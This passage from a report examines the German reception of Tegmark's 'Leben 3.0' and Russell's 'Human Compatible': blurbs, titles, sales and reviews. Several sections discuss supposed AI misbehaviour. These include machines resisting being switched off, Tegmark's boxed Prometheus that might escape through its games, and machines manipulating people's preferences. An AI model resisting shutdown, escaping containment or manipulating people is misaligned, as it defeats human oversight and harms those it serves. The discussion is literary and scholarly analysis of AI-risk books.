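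The exact month Russell's book came out is harder to settle. SPS-Magazin, a trade magazine for industrial automation, mentioned it briefly in its July 2020 issue, but a magazine can work from an announcement. The FAZ reviewed it on 4 August. The web address of mitp's e-book sample on Onleihe, a lending platform used by German public libraries, contains the digits 20200716, which look like the date 16 July 2020. June is still possible, since a publisher may upload an e-book some time after the printed copies go on sale, but July fits slightly better because four more of the notices that mitp quotes date from August.

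### Titles and translation

Ullstein translated Tegmark's title and subtitle almost word for word, rendering "Being Human in the Age of Artificial Intelligence" as "Mensch sein im Zeitalter künstlicher Intelligenz". Nothing on the title page indicates that Tegmark thinks humanity might not survive.

mitp left "Human Compatible" in English. A German version was available, since the FAZ's reviewer wrote of "humankompatible KI" in a passage that mitp now uses as advertising. But the English phrase is also part of the name of Russell's research centre, and computing readers in Germany are used to English terms. One practical result is that the German and English editions share a main title, so a sales rank or a library entry for "Human Compatible" may belong to either.

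The subtitle changed more, from "Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control" to "Künstliche Intelligenz und wie der Mensch die Kontrolle über superintelligente Maschinen behält" (artificial intelligence and how humans keep control over superintelligent machines). The German version advertises a solution to the problem named in the English one. It also avoids the ambiguity of "Kontrolle" by specifying that humans are to control the machines.

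The text accommodates general readers more than the cover does. Russell opens with an anecdote about David Lodge's campus novels, and mitp's edition gives the novels' German titles, with the originals in brackets. It explains that "KI" is also called "AI", but keeps "Machine Learning" and "Deep Learning" in English. In the foreword, Russell addresses all interested readers and promises that the first three chapters require no technical training. He also hopes that many AI specialists will read the book and reconsider their basic assumptions. The book has 40 pages of appendices for readers who want to go deeper, and 44 pages of notes.

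The foreword also contains a larger promise, that the approach in the last four chapters will guarantee that machines remain useful to people for all time. Given the limits of the off-switch proof, a technically trained reader had good reason to scrutinize the word "garantieren".

### How the publishers presented the authors

mitp's blurb begins with the question of whether machines will soon be more intelligent than humans in nearly every field. It calls the development of a superintelligence a serious risk, because once one exists "können wir nicht mehr einfach den Stecker ziehen" (we can no longer simply pull the plug). So mitp put the most disputed part of the book first. It could have led with the present-day harms that Russell also covers, such as deepfakes and job losses.

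Searches did not turn up Ullstein's own blurb for "Leben 3.0", so Penguin's English blurb is only a rough guide to how Ullstein presented the book. Penguin's blurb begins by discussing a new era in which AI transforms "war, crime, justice, jobs and society", and what it means to be human. In the version on Apple's page, the possibility that machines might replace people altogether comes up in a series of questions, after malfunctions, hacking and autonomous weapons. A reader could buy the book out of curiosity about the future without expecting an argument about extinction.

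Both publishers recommend their author in nearly the same way. Penguin says nobody is "better situated to explore that future" than Tegmark, and mitp says nobody can better judge the opportunities and risks of AI than Russell. Judging the risks takes an AI researcher, whereas an imaginative scientist from any field could explore the future. mitp also understates Russell's experience, saying he has worked at the forefront of AI research for more than a decade when he had been a professor since at least the mid-1980s.

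Penguin puts Stephen Hawking first among the recommendations it prints for "Life 3.0". Another reviewer credits Tegmark with a "unique vantage point" as an eminent physicist and the head of the Future of Life Institute. Hawking was famous far beyond physics and would have impressed buyers who had never heard of Tegmark.

mitp prints a line from the Guardian of 24 October 2019, calling Russell's the most important book on AI "in diesem Jahr" (this year), although by the time Germans could buy the translation the year in question was over. The other two recommendations are from Judea Pearl and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They would mean a great deal to a programmer and probably less to a regular reader of the Feuilleton. Bengio's summary of the danger is more exact than the blurb's: machines that do what people ask of them, but not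 what people actually want.

The German version of Pearl's recommendation has an ellipsis between its two sentences and omits the contrast with "outside alarmists and futurists". Whatever mitp's reason for the cut, German buyers did not see the most direct statement that an AI professor deserves more trust on this subject than an outsider does.

### The notices that mitp collected

Under the blurb, mitp quotes twelve German-language outlets. Nine of the notices date from 2020, two from 2021 and one, by the Spiegel columnist Christian Stöcker, from July 2023. The FAZ is the only daily newspaper among the outlets. The rest include the men's magazine GQ, the online marketing magazine Website Boosting, the blog of the IT company Materna, and cafm-news, a site about software for managing buildings. Another notice comes from ekz, a company that supplies public libraries.

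This is roughly what one would expect from a computing publisher, whose press contacts are in the trade. Russell's argument about superintelligence thus reached people who run websites and office buildings and may not read the Feuilleton. But publishers choose quotations to sell books, so they would leave out hostile reviews, as well as respectful ones without a usable sentence. We therefore can't use the selection to judge how much resistance there was.

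Several of the notices are hardly reviews. The blurb's phrase "neue Perspektiven und Lösungswege" (new perspectives and solutions) recurs, exactly or nearly, in the quotations from GQ, ind-ai.net and iqhaus.de. The ekz notice closely follows another sentence of the blurb, then adds its own judgement that the book is well constructed for teaching purposes. SPS-Magazin's line that the book is for all interested readers as well as AI specialists is close to a sentence in Russell's foreword. In the openta.net quotation, the book "verspricht" (promises) plenty of material for critical reading, which suggests that the reviewer may not have finished it.

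So at least four of the twelve quotations largely repeat what the publisher or the author had already written, and a fifth does so in part. These quotations show that mitp spread its message, but they are very weak evidence that German readers found the thesis convincing.

### Sales and the Spiegel list

It is unclear how many copies the German editions sold, or whether either reached the Spiegel bestseller list. Penguin advertises the English paperback of "Life 3.0" as an international bestseller and one of Barack Obama's favourite books of 2018, but gives no sales figures or countries. Osiander lists the same paperback at sales rank 21,684, but this is the shop's own undated ranking of an English edition, so it doesn't show how well "Leben 3.0" sold.

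A place on the Spiegel list would be better evidence, but it wouldn't show how many copies a book sold, because the list ranks books against whatever else is selling that week. buchreport, which compiles the list, calls the fourth quarter the strongest of the year for revenue, so tenth place in late November would normally take more copies than tenth place in July. If the publication dates usually given are right, Tegmark's book came out in the Christmas season and Russell's in the summer, so the same rank would normally mean more copies sold for Tegmark's.

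The two books might also have been on different lists. In September 2023, buchreport ranked hardcovers and paperbacks separately and divided each into fiction and non-fiction. Under that system, Russell's paperback would not have competed with hardcover biographies such as Walter Isaacson's "Elon Musk", which entered the hardcover non-fiction list in second place that month. If Ullstein's first edition of "Leben 3.0" was a hardcover, the two books would have had different rivals even in the same week. In 2020, Russell's book also had competition from a bestseller on AI by the philosopher Richard David Precht.

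A book "on the bestseller list" can rank well below the top 20. For example, buchreport describes novels at 34 and 36 as having made it onto the lower part of the list.

A book's peak position is also a poor guide to how long it kept selling. According to buchreport, two winners of the Deutscher Buchpreis, the main German prize for novels, peaked at number four, but "Du stirbst nicht", the 2009 winner, stayed on the list for 18 weeks and "Das Ungeheuer", the 2013 winner, for seven. The 2015 winner peaked at number eight but stayed for 16 weeks.

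Weekly lists also favour books that sell quickly on release. In that September issue, 14 of the top 20 hardcovers had come out in August or September. Specialist books often sell modestly for years and may never appear on a list. mitp was still adding press quotations in 2023, which suggests it thought "Human Compatible" was worth promoting three years after publication. That and the reprints of "Superintelligenz" are signs of steady demand, but neither shows how many copies were sold.

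Price also affects a ranking by revenue. In one week of September 2023, according to the market researcher Media Control (not the Spiegel list), a 42-euro novel by Walter Moers earned more than any other book in Germany but was only third by copies sold. At 15 euros, "Human Compatible" would have had to sell nearly three copies to earn as much as one copy of Moers's novel.

Prizes can also raise a book's sales. According to buchreport, Saša Stanišić's "Herkunft" had been selling respectably since the spring of 2019, and winning the Buchpreis brought extra demand that lasted into the following year. The Buchpreis is only for novels, and the nearest non-fiction equivalents are the "Wissensbuch des Jahres", an award for popular science books, and the "Sachbuch-Bestenliste", a list of critics' recommendations. It is unconfirmed whether "Leben 3.0" or "Human Compatible" featured in either. Both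 reflect a jury's opinion, so inclusion would be better evidence of critical opinion than of sales.

Even complete sales figures for the German editions would leave out Germans who read the books in English. Penguin's English e-book of "Life 3.0" was on sale before the translation, if the November date is correct, and the paperback followed in July 2018. Osiander has cut the price of the Penguin paperback from 16.50 to 11.99 euros, five euros less than the German edition. German law requires shops to charge the publisher's fixed price for new German books but generally lets them discount English imports. People in computing or the sciences who read English every day had little reason to wait for the translation or pay more for it.

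## How did German-language reviewers judge "Leben 3.0"?

The only German-language review of "Leben 3.0" found for this report is about a hundred words long. It appeared in *Rezensionen* (Eberl and Huber, 2020), which covered eleven books on AI and related mathematics in the April issue of Physik Journal, a magazine for physicists. Ulrich Eberl, who wrote the review of Tegmark's book, did not object to the claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic.

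Searches naming Perlentaucher, the FAZ, Deutschlandfunk, Deutschlandfunk Kultur, Spektrum der Wissenschaft, the Austrian daily Der Standard and the review website socialnet returned no review of the book. Almost all the results were in English, so reviews in these outlets may well exist. One short notice in a physics magazine is not enough to show how the culture pages of German-language newspapers judged the book.

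### The notice in Physik Journal

Eberl writes popular books about robots and AI and often lectures on both subjects. In a box in the same column, a colleague praises his "Smarte Maschinen" as excellently researched. Eberl's work is therefore closer to Tegmark's than a newspaper critic's would be, and he already knew the subject well.

He and Marco Huber sorted the books into four groups: a standard textbook, titles for beginners, titles for advanced readers, and "Was bringt die Zukunft?" (What will the future bring?). "Leben 3.0" is in the last group, with Bostrom's "Superintelligenz", the English edition of Russell's book, and "Cyberwar", by Constanze Kurz and Frank Rieger, about attacks on networked devices.

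Eberl introduces Tegmark as an astrophysicist and philosopher of science who regards AI as "Leben 3.0", a form of life that is no longer tied to biological material and could therefore become far more capable than the human brain. Eberl writes that it does not matter to Tegmark whether this happens in 30 or 300 years, because his subject is how humanity can benefit from it and avoid perishing. Tegmark asks how people can teach machines morals and give them the right goals, which they will keep even if they develop a consciousness of their own. Eberl ends with Tegmark's scenarios, "von denen allerdings kaum eines für die Menschheit wirklich erfreulich ist" (hardly any of which is really pleasant for humanity).

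Eberl puts the first two claims in the subjunctive ("gebunden sei", "könne"), which German writers usually use to report a view without endorsing it. He then switches to the indicative, and his phrase about 30 or 300 years implies that such machines will arrive eventually. This is at most a hint that he accepted the premise himself, because he is still describing what matters to Tegmark.

Eberl neither recommends nor criticises "Leben 3.0". The format allowed for verdicts, since he calls Bostrom's book an important warning and Kurz and Rieger knowledgeable. Tegmark may have impressed him less, or the summary may have left him no space for a verdict. Columns like this also tend to feature books that the reviewers think worth reading, so they leave out many hostile verdicts. The lack of an objection is therefore weak evidence that Eberl agreed with Tegmark.

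### How well the notice matches the book

Eberl simplifies the idea in the title. He leaves out Tegmark's three stages of life and the ability to redesign hardware, and describes Life 3.0 as AI that does not need biology, a description that would also fit a chess computer.

His inference, marked by "daher" (therefore), also skips a step. If intelligence does not require a brain, a machine could in principle match one. To conclude that a machine could become far more capable than a brain, Tegmark also needs the premise that the laws of physics allow much more intelligence than brains have. Eberl does not mention this premise, though a sceptical physicist might have wanted to examine it.

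The remark about 30 or 300 years is fair to Tegmark's argument that such machines are possible, because that argument doesn't depend on a date. The date matters more to his argument for acting now. Many people alive today will have to deal with superintelligence if it is 30 years away, but if it is 300 years away, a critic could reasonably ask why anyone should work on it before more pressing problems. Tegmark gives the date some importance too. In the German paperback, he asks readers before the opening story whether they believe superhuman intelligence can emerge this century, and sends those who answer no straight to chapter 1, on page 39.

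Eberl also brings consciousness into the question of goals. Tegmark worries that a machine might abandon its goals as it becomes more intelligent, which could happen without consciousness. He discusses goals in chapter 7 and consciousness separately in chapter 8. Someone who had read only Eberl's notice and thought machines would never be conscious could wrongly conclude that the danger would never arise.

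### Are the scenarios really so bleak?

Eberl comes closest to a judgement in his last sentence, which can be compared with the twelve scenarios in chapter 5 and the five that Ullstein chose for its blurb.

| Heading in the German edition | Meaning | Approximate pages | In the blurb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertäres Utopia | Libertarian utopia | 7 | No |
| Wohlwollender Diktator | Benevolent dictator | 6 | No |
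| Egalitäres Utopia | Egalitarian utopia | 5 | Yes |
| Torwächter | Gatekeeper | 2 | No |
| Schutzgott | Protector god | 2 | No |
| Versklavter Gott | Enslaved god | 9 | Yes |
| Eroberer | Conquerors | 5 | Yes |
| Nachkommen | Descendants | 3 | No |
| Zoowärter | Zookeeper | 1 | No |
| 1984 | Surveillance state | 4 | No |
| Rückfall | Return to simpler technology | 2 | Yes, as "Umkehr" |
| Selbstzerstörung | Self-destruction | 8 | Yes |

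Tegmark calls two of the twelve scenarios utopias, and he starts with the friendlier ones. The first three take up about 18 of the 54 pages, compared with only nine for the three in which machines replace people or keep them like zoo animals. "Hardly any" is therefore a stricter judgement than Tegmark's own labels suggest. It is easier to defend if a pleasant future has to be one that people control, since that rules out rule by a benevolent dictator.

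The five scenarios in Ullstein's blurb are darker as a selection than the chapter they come from. Humanity is destroyed in two of them and gives up advanced technology in a third. The blurb leaves out the libertarian utopia, the benevolent dictator and the protector god. Eberl may have formed his impression from the book alone, but anyone who read the blurb first would have expected a bleak book.

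### How Ullstein presented Tegmark

The bookseller ebook.de prints a longer version of the blurb for Tegmark's book. This version includes the question "Neigt sich die Ära der Menschen dem Ende zu?" (Is the age of humans coming to an end?) and describes his findings as breathtaking and deeply disturbing. It is much closer to mitp's talk of pulling the plug than to Penguin's gentler English blurb, so German buyers of "Leben 3.0" could clearly see that the book contained a warning.

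Ullstein also promises in the blurb that the book will show what awaits humanity "anhand der neusten Forschung" (on the basis of the latest research). Tegmark makes no such forecast, and he follows the twelve scenarios with a section headed "Was wollen Sie?" (What do you want?). If a reviewer relied on the blurb and accused him of presenting guesses as research results, Ullstein would be partly to blame.

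The longer blurb calls the Massachusetts Institute of Technology a "Nobelpreis-Schmiede", a place that produces Nobel Prize winners, and says that leading AI developers give Tegmark exclusive access to their laboratories. Ullstein thus used his position as a physicist to impress buyers, and his contacts to make up for the fact that he was an outsider to AI.

The author's note in the paperback mentions Tegmark's professorship, his membership of the American Physical Society and his post as scientific director of the Foundational Questions Institute. It omits the Future of Life Institute, although he dedicates the book to its team and tells its story in an afterword of nearly 30 pages. A reviewer who relied on the note would have learned that Tegmark was a physicist with an interest in AI, but might have missed that he was also campaigning on the subject.

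Eberl did not use Tegmark's profession for or against him. He was writing for physicists and could easily have remarked on a colleague's scientific authority. He even added the label "Wissenschaftsphilosoph", which is not in Ullstein's note. This brought Tegmark closer to Bostrom, whom Eberl introduces as a philosopher. At least this reviewer did not distinguish sharply between a physicist's warning and a philosopher's.

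Ullstein published the unabridged paperback in January 2019 and printed it again that year. The second printing, whose size is unknown, indicates continued demand. Eberl and Huber still list the 2017 hardcover, at 26 euros, rather than the paperback.

### The charge of speculation

Reviewers of the English edition were more willing than German-language reviewers to argue with Tegmark. The American trade magazine Kirkus Reviews called the book "expert but often wildly speculative". It was most likely referring to the opening story about the Omega Team and its self-improving program, Prometheus, although Tegmark supports the story with a lot of arithmetic.

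The team rents computers from Amazon and has Prometheus's programs do small online jobs on them. Each dollar spent on computing brings in more than two, and customers usually pay after about eight hours. The team reinvests the money, so its funds double three times a day:

- growth per hour: 2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09, or 9 per cent
- growth per day: 2³ = 8, or eightfold

At that rate, a thousand dollars would become about a million in 80 hours. The growth stops once the team is earning a million dollars a day, because higher earnings would attract attention.

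The team then considers selling computer games. Its benchmark is "Skyrim", which earned more than 400 million dollars in its first week in 2011. The team believes Prometheus could design an equally addictive game within a day, using a million dollars' worth of computing. If such a game brought in 250 million dollars in a week, the investment would double about eight times in eight days, or grow by 3 per cent an hour.

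The sums are correct, but they rest on the assumption that Prometheus could go from slightly worse than its makers at programming AI at 9 a.m. to far better by 2 p.m. Hanson disputes this kind of leap, and no calculation about online jobs can justify it. The charge of speculation is therefore fair for the tale but weaker for the book as a whole, because the tale ends before page 39, Tegmark lets doubters skip it, and he considers slower takeoffs too.

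Leonardo Impett makes a more philosophical objection in *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for the left-wing journal New Left Review. He calls Tegmark's approach a "technofuturist version of Pascal's wager". The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because the possible reward is infinite, which justifies the bet even if the chance of winning is small.

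The same reasoning can be applied to precautions. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L by p. It is worth taking if

p × L > C

If the loss is a thousand times the cost of the precaution, the precaution is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by more than one in a thousand. If the loss is infinite, any reduction is enough, and nobody needs evidence about how likely the disaster is. Pascal's reasoning is suspect because it would justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined catastrophe.

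Impett's comparison has some force against chapter 6, in which Tegmark considers what life could achieve in the cosmos over billions of years. The more of that future a reader counts as lost in an extinction, the smaller the probability needed to justify action. But Tegmark also compares AI with nuclear reactors, whose engineers take precautions against accidents they consider realistic. Impett himself writes that Tegmark treats the rise of AI as "a non-negligible possibility". If that is right, the argument does not depend on an infinite loss, and the dispute is about how probable a catastrophe is.

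### Can a machine want anything?

Eberl takes it for granted that engineers can give machines goals, and he worries about whether those goals will be the right ones. He does not object, as critics of AI warnings often do, that machines have no desires and so cannot pursue aims against people.

Tegmark prepares his answer in the first dozen pages of chapter 7. He looks for the origin of goals in physics, then follows them through evolution and the psychology of people, who pursue some goals and rebel against others. He turns last to machines, to which people pass on their own goals. This order suits a physicist because it presents goals as something nature produced long before minds like ours existed.

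A critic could reply that Tegmark is stretching the word. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees, but few people would say that it wants to. This objection matters little for the warning, as Tegmark's example of the heat-seeking missile shows. It has more force against the "descendants" scenario, because if the machines that replaced people felt nothing, they would be much harder to see as a continuation of humanity.

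### Distant dangers and present ones

Readers who think superintelligence distracts from today's problems could cite the table of contents of "Leben 3.0" both for and against Tegmark. He does not ignore the present, but chapter 3, on the near future, takes up only about 76 pages, or roughly 15 per cent of the text before the notes. It covers software errors, laws, weapons and jobs, with about 12 pages on weapons and 17 on jobs and wages.

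But chapter 6, which covers the next billions of years, is almost as long, at about 68 pages. Privacy has no separate heading, although data protection was a frequent worry in the German coverage. A German critic could fairly have complained about these proportions without disputing the danger.

Eberl's summary skips the near future, going straight from the nature of AI to humanity's survival. In the same column he praises Kurz and Rieger for showing how business and society can protect themselves against cyberattacks, but he offers no similar praise for Tegmark's proposals. He might prefer books about nearer dangers with clearer remedies, but two short notices are too little evidence to establish this.

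### Is it Silicon Valley ideology?

Another objection is that books like Tegmark's express the technology industry's view that a few brilliant founders decide everyone's future. Impett comes close to this objection when he groups "Life 3.0" with "hardly less alarmist 'non-fiction' books", putting "non-fiction" in quotation marks.

Such a critic can find plenty of material in the Omega tale. A charismatic company boss picks his researchers partly for their idealism, and they keep their plan secret from governments and most of their colleagues. They believe somebody with worse ideals will build the machine if they don't. Tegmark thanks Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, among others, for comments on parts of the manuscript.

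Tegmark also gives readers reason to distrust the team by comparing its members' motives with those of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project and built the atomic bomb. The central idea comes from the English mathematician Irving Good rather than from Silicon Valley. Tegmark quotes Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. Good called the first such machine the last invention people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

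The Omegas take that condition seriously. They keep Prometheus off the internet because they don't know what goals it may develop as it improves itself. When a security specialist warns that it could escape through the games it writes, they drop the games, although these could have earned them billions. For the audio transcription jobs, they test Prometheus's software inside a simulated computer nicknamed "Büchse der Pandora" (Pandora's box). For each job, the computer receives one sound file and produces one text file, then its memory is wiped and the program reinstalled.

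Tegmark describes a company that is cautious about its machine but accountable to nobody for its use. A critic worried about the power of technology companies could cite the tale as evidence, whether or not Tegmark intended that.

### Style and comparisons

Eberl doesn't comment on Tegmark's writing, though he warns that Bostrom's book is not very easy to read. Hubert Mania's translation of the opening is colloquial. The Omegas dream of a "Riesenreibach" (a killing) on the stock market, and Prometheus thinks through a problem in the time it takes them to down a can of Red Bull. Tegmark thanks Phillip Helbig for commenting on both the English draft and the German translation. The search found no German reviewer who called the tone too breezy for a book about extinction, though some readers of the Feuilleton might have thought so.

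English-language critics differed over the book's style and its author's profession. *Safeguards that'll ensure we survive the rise of superintelligent robots* (2017), a review on the South African news site TimesLIVE, praises Tegmark for explaining ideas from computing to cosmology, defining his terms and writing with "intellectual modesty". It treats his range as a physicist as a strength. Keating, a physicist himself, found the case for danger persuasive. Impett is less enthusiastic, and recounts Tegmark's move from economics to physics and his nickname for himself, "Mad Max".

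Eberl reviews Bostrom's book immediately before Tegmark's but does not compare the two. He mentions neither Harari nor Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor known for predicting a technological "singularity", a term Eberl uses only in his notice on Bostrom. Impett pairs Tegmark with Bostrom as Swedish-born public intellectuals at English-speaking universities. TimesLIVE ranks "Life 3.0" with "Superintelligence" among the best books on the subject and calls it more scientifically and philosophically reliable than Harari's "peculiar" "Homo Deus".

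Anne Lauscher, of the University of Mannheim, reviewed the American paperback in English for the international journal Internet Histories in 2019. Her review is therefore easy to miss in a search for German ones, and it is only loosely part of the book's reception in Germany.

In *The Rhetoric of Non-Knowledge in Popularizations of Artificial Intelligence*, Meyer (2025) returns to the comparison with Harari. He reads "Homo Deus" and "Life 3.0" as futurological writing and studies the different levels of "non-knowledge" in them. Unlike Eberl, who has to take a position on the science because he asks whether superintelligence is possible, Meyer can examine how an author writes about what nobody knows without deciding whether the warning is true.

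## How did German-language reviewers judge "Human Compatible"?

Searches found no German-language reviewer who rejected Russell's claim that advanced AI could be catastrophic. But they found only two complete reviews: a short April 2020 notice of the English edition and a long, enthusiastic 2022 review of the German edition. For the months after the translation came out, the only evidence is a set of quotations its publisher selected.

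### Reviews on publication

The FAZ's review of 4 August is the most prominent of the 2020 reviews that mitp quotes. Its reviewer warns "Ohne Sicherheitsnetz sind wir erledigt" (without a safety net we are done for), finds the book's real value in its proposals for human-compatible AI, and says it is high time to fight for our place in evolution. The reviewer seems to have agreed that the danger is real and to have welcomed the proposals. But mitp left out text in two places, and the missing passages may have included objections.

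In *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, Wiederstein (2019) asked Russell how to stop intelligent machines from "turning us off" as competitors in a race for power. Russell replied that the problem came from machines pursuing incorrect or incomplete objectives, and that power and winning were not really the issue.

The reviewer for cafm-news, a site about building-management software, found the book worth reading for its analysis of the problem alone and called the solution "fast schon das Sahnehäubchen" (almost the icing on the cake). Website Boosting called the style typically American, although Russell is English. The reviewer for iqhaus.de praised Russell for not taking too rigid a position, although he thinks his whole field rests on a mistake. Later notices were no more critical. In 2021 the book magazine Pro Zukunft listed the book's contents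 as a history of AI, an analysis of its current state and a proposal for making it safe. In 2023 Christian Stöcker commended the "heiter-ironische" (cheerfully ironic) thought experiments.

The searches covered only some of the outlets where a longer review might have appeared:

| Outlet | Result |
|---|---|
| FAZ | Excerpts from one review, but not the full text |
| Perlentaucher | No entry found |
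| c't and the news site heise | No review found |
| Spektrum der Wissenschaft | No review found |
| Deutschlandfunk, Neue Zürcher Zeitung | Not searched |
| iX, Informatik Spektrum, KI | Not searched |

iX is a magazine for IT professionals, and Informatik Spektrum and KI are computer science journals. Their reviewers would have been the most likely to test Russell's off-switch proof, so the record is thinnest where technical criticism is most probable.

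### A physics magazine on the English edition

Physik Journal reviewed the English paperback in April 2020, about three months before the translation came out. Marco Huber reviewed it in a column he shared with Ulrich Eberl. Huber otherwise covered the technical titles, while Eberl reviewed the other three books about the future. Huber begins by saying that many scientists are trying to build an AI that equals or surpasses humans, while many people fear such an AI. He says Russell shows how capable today's systems are and what is still missing for superhuman AI. Russell's future machines would observe people, learn their preferences and goals, and serve them, which would prevent conflicts of "Mensch gegen Maschine" (human against machine).

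Huber gives no verdict on the danger or the remedy. He also leaves out the second of Russell's three principles, the machine's uncertainty about human preferences, on which the off-switch argument depends. His description would therefore also fit a machine that had observed people and become certain of their preferences.

The column opens with Russell and Norvig's textbook, which the two reviewers recommend to everyone who wants to understand AI. Huber introduces Russell as co-author of that standard work but doesn't use his standing as a reason to believe the warning. Neither Bostrom nor Tegmark had written a comparable work.

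### Dorothea Kolossa's review

The fullest German-language review, Kolossa (2022), *Stuart Russell*, came out two years after the translation, so it is not part of the book's reception in 2020. It appeared in FIfF-Kommunikation, the magazine of an association of computer scientists who campaign for peace and social responsibility. Dorothea Kolossa is professor of cognitive signal processing at the Ruhr University Bochum and works on machine learning for speech and other data that unfold over time.

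Kolossa says at the outset that many people, herself included ("auch von mir"), regard current developments in AI as an existential risk. She also expects great benefits, saying that AI could relieve people of dull work, speed up progress in medicine and environmental technology, and even help contain other existential risks.

She explains the danger through cost functions. A cost function is a formula that gives a number for how bad a result is, and the machine looks for the behaviour that makes the number as small as possible. Her example is a route planner:

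F = travel time

Anything missing from the formula has no effect on the machine's choices. This planner would choose an option that saved a second, however much noise, fuel use or danger to pedestrians it involved. Its designers could add terms for all of these, but Kolossa argues that something important will always be missing, and that a powerful machine pursuing the formula single-mindedly will then cause a catastrophe. She retells the Midas story and adds a grimmer case, in which a machine that must minimise human suffering can reach a stable solution at exactly zero. She leaves readers to work out that there is no suffering when there are no people. She also asks them to write down a cost function that a machine could pursue to the end, with all its power, without creating an existential problem.

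Like Bostrom, Kolossa expects such a machine to resist being switched off. She adds that AlphaGo, in its small artificial world, could already plan further ahead than any human who might want to turn it off. She thinks technical limits have so far kept this problem fairly harmless, but that many of them are disappearing, including some that should prevent people from arming AI systems.

She then extends the argument to people who work with machines. In war, and often on the stock exchange, the operator uses the system without questioning it, so the two together can behave much like a machine with a fixed goal. Readers of a peace magazine could accept this point even if they doubted that superintelligence would ever exist.

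### What Kolossa adds to the three principles

Kolossa presents Russell's principles as the solution and explains the second more fully than Huber does. The machine has to represent its ignorance of human preferences and try to reduce it, though it can never remove it completely, because preferences differ between people and situations and change over time. It should therefore choose the action with the best expected match to human preferences, given everything it thinks people might want. In an extreme case, that action could be to switch itself off.

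Kolossa concludes that machines built on Russell's principles will remain under human control even if they have outstanding intelligence and vast resources. The off-switch proof doesn't support a claim this strong, and she doesn't mention the proof's assumptions.

Her last section is more cautious. She says Russell's concept raises at least as many questions as it answers, and names three that could occupy researchers for decades:

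- How exactly should a machine model human preferences?
- How can its designers make sure that it does not underestimate its own uncertainty?
- How can it find the best action when many people have changing and competing goals?

Kolossa's question about uncertainty raised the same problem that Neth illustrated three years later with the altered hotel example, in which a robot that is too confident has little reason to ask. She had therefore found a weakness in the remedy, but it did not make her doubt the danger.

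Kolossa nevertheless calls Russell's path the only responsible one for machine learning. This is the least supported claim in her review, because she doesn't compare his approach with any other. She asks researchers to rally behind it as mathematicians did behind David Hilbert, who in the 1920s wanted to secure the foundations of mathematics by proving it free of contradictions. She admits that the goal may be too ambitious, "wie schon bei Hilbert" (as it was with Hilbert). Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that Hilbert's programme could not succeed in its original form, but the attempt produced much of modern logic. The comparison suits Russell's project better than Russell's own promise of a guarantee, because a research programme can be worth pursuing even if it never produces the final proof.

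Kolossa gives the book her strongest recommendation and calls it rigorously argued. She dates the English original to April 2020, but it came out on 8 October 2019, as Kirkus Reviews records. She may have taken the date from Penguin's British paperback, which the bookseller bgb-online lists under 30 April 2020. She dates the translation to June 2020, but given her earlier error, that is not enough to establish whether it came out in June or July.

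### Whose preferences count?

Russell devotes his ninth chapter, "Komplikationen: Wir" (Complications: Us, 36 pages in the mitp edition), to Kolossa's question about competing goals. A machine that served only its owner would do so at everyone else's expense. Russell therefore considers machines that add up the preferences of everyone affected, an approach he takes from the economist John Harsanyi. He also discusses an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. If one person got far more satisfaction out of everything than anyone else, a machine that added up satisfaction would give that person everything.

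Malice causes another difficulty. Russell describes concern for others with a "Fürsorgefaktor" (caring factor), which can be written as C:

Anna's total benefit = her own well-being + C × Bernd's well-being

Anna is glad when Bernd does well if C is positive, and enjoys his misfortune if it is negative. Suppose a plan would lower Bernd's well-being by 10 points and not directly benefit anyone else. If Anna's C is -0.5, his loss adds 5 points to her well-being. The total is -10 + 5 = -5, so the machine rejects the plan. With three people like Anna, the total is -10 + 15 = +5, so the machine would accept the plan and harm Bernd because they enjoy it.

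Russell's answer, following Harsanyi, is that designers should give malice no weight. The plan then scores -10 however many people dislike Bernd. Russell was more tentative in his getAbstract Journal interview, where he said machines "may need to treat differently" those who actively prefer the suffering of others, and that he was working with moral philosophers on the question. The exception solves the example, but somebody has to decide which preferences are malicious. Envy has the same form as Anna's spite, and Russell discusses goods that people value partly because others do not have them. A machine that ignored every such wish would ignore much of what ordinary people want.

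### Does behaviour reveal what people want?

The interviewer asked Russell whether using human behaviour as a machine's only source of information might be "the most dangerous setup of all". Russell replied that it was unavoidable. He counts speech and the historical record as behaviour, and he sees neuroscience, such as brain scans of patients who cannot communicate, as the only other plausible source.

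He also denied that machines would pick up human vices, any more than criminologists become criminals. His example is an official who demands bribes for building permits because he can't afford to send his children to university. A machine watching him would learn that he badly wants his children to be educated and look for ways to help him that harm nobody, rather than learn to take bribes itself.

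This works if the machine can distinguish a person's aims from the means he chooses. But the same behaviour can fit several explanations. Someone who loses a game of Go may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. The machine cannot determine which from the moves alone, so it also needs a theory of how people make mistakes. In the interview, Russell acknowledged that his early proofs would need unreasonably strong assumptions, such as human rationality, and said that researchers could relax them later.

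People may also lack settled preferences for a machine to discover. Russell discusses an experiment by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In one trial, volunteers held a hand in painfully cold water for a minute. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for another half-minute while the water became slightly less cold. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it added half a minute of pain to the shorter one. A machine could follow their choice or spare them the extra pain, and either could count as respecting their preferences.

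Kolossa noted that preferences also change, and she took this as a reason for the machine to remain uncertain. This only partly solves the problem, because the machine may cause the change. Russell said researchers must guard against machines that manipulate people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which he says social media algorithms already do.

### Is superintelligence near enough to matter?

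In the passages found, no German-language reviewer dismissed the book on the ground that superintelligence was too far off. That objection was common elsewhere. In March 2020, the website TechTalks wrote that virtually all the leading figures in AI expected human-level machines to be at least half a century away, though it recommended taking Russell's warning seriously. When the getAbstract interviewer asked whether AI was just another bubble, Russell agreed that earlier bubbles had burst in the late 1960s and late 1980s, but said the technology now worked well for the right applications.

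He also agreed that human-level AI needed several more breakthroughs, and named four abilities that machines lacked in 2019:

- real understanding of language
- control over their own thinking, so that they spend it on what matters
- learning that builds on what they already know
- planning over long periods

Russell considered planning most important. AlphaGo could look 60 or more moves ahead, but driving to work involves tens of millions of small muscle movements. People manage this by thinking on many levels at once, from turning the wheel slightly to bringing up children. He added that breakthroughs can come overnight, as the nuclear chain reaction did.

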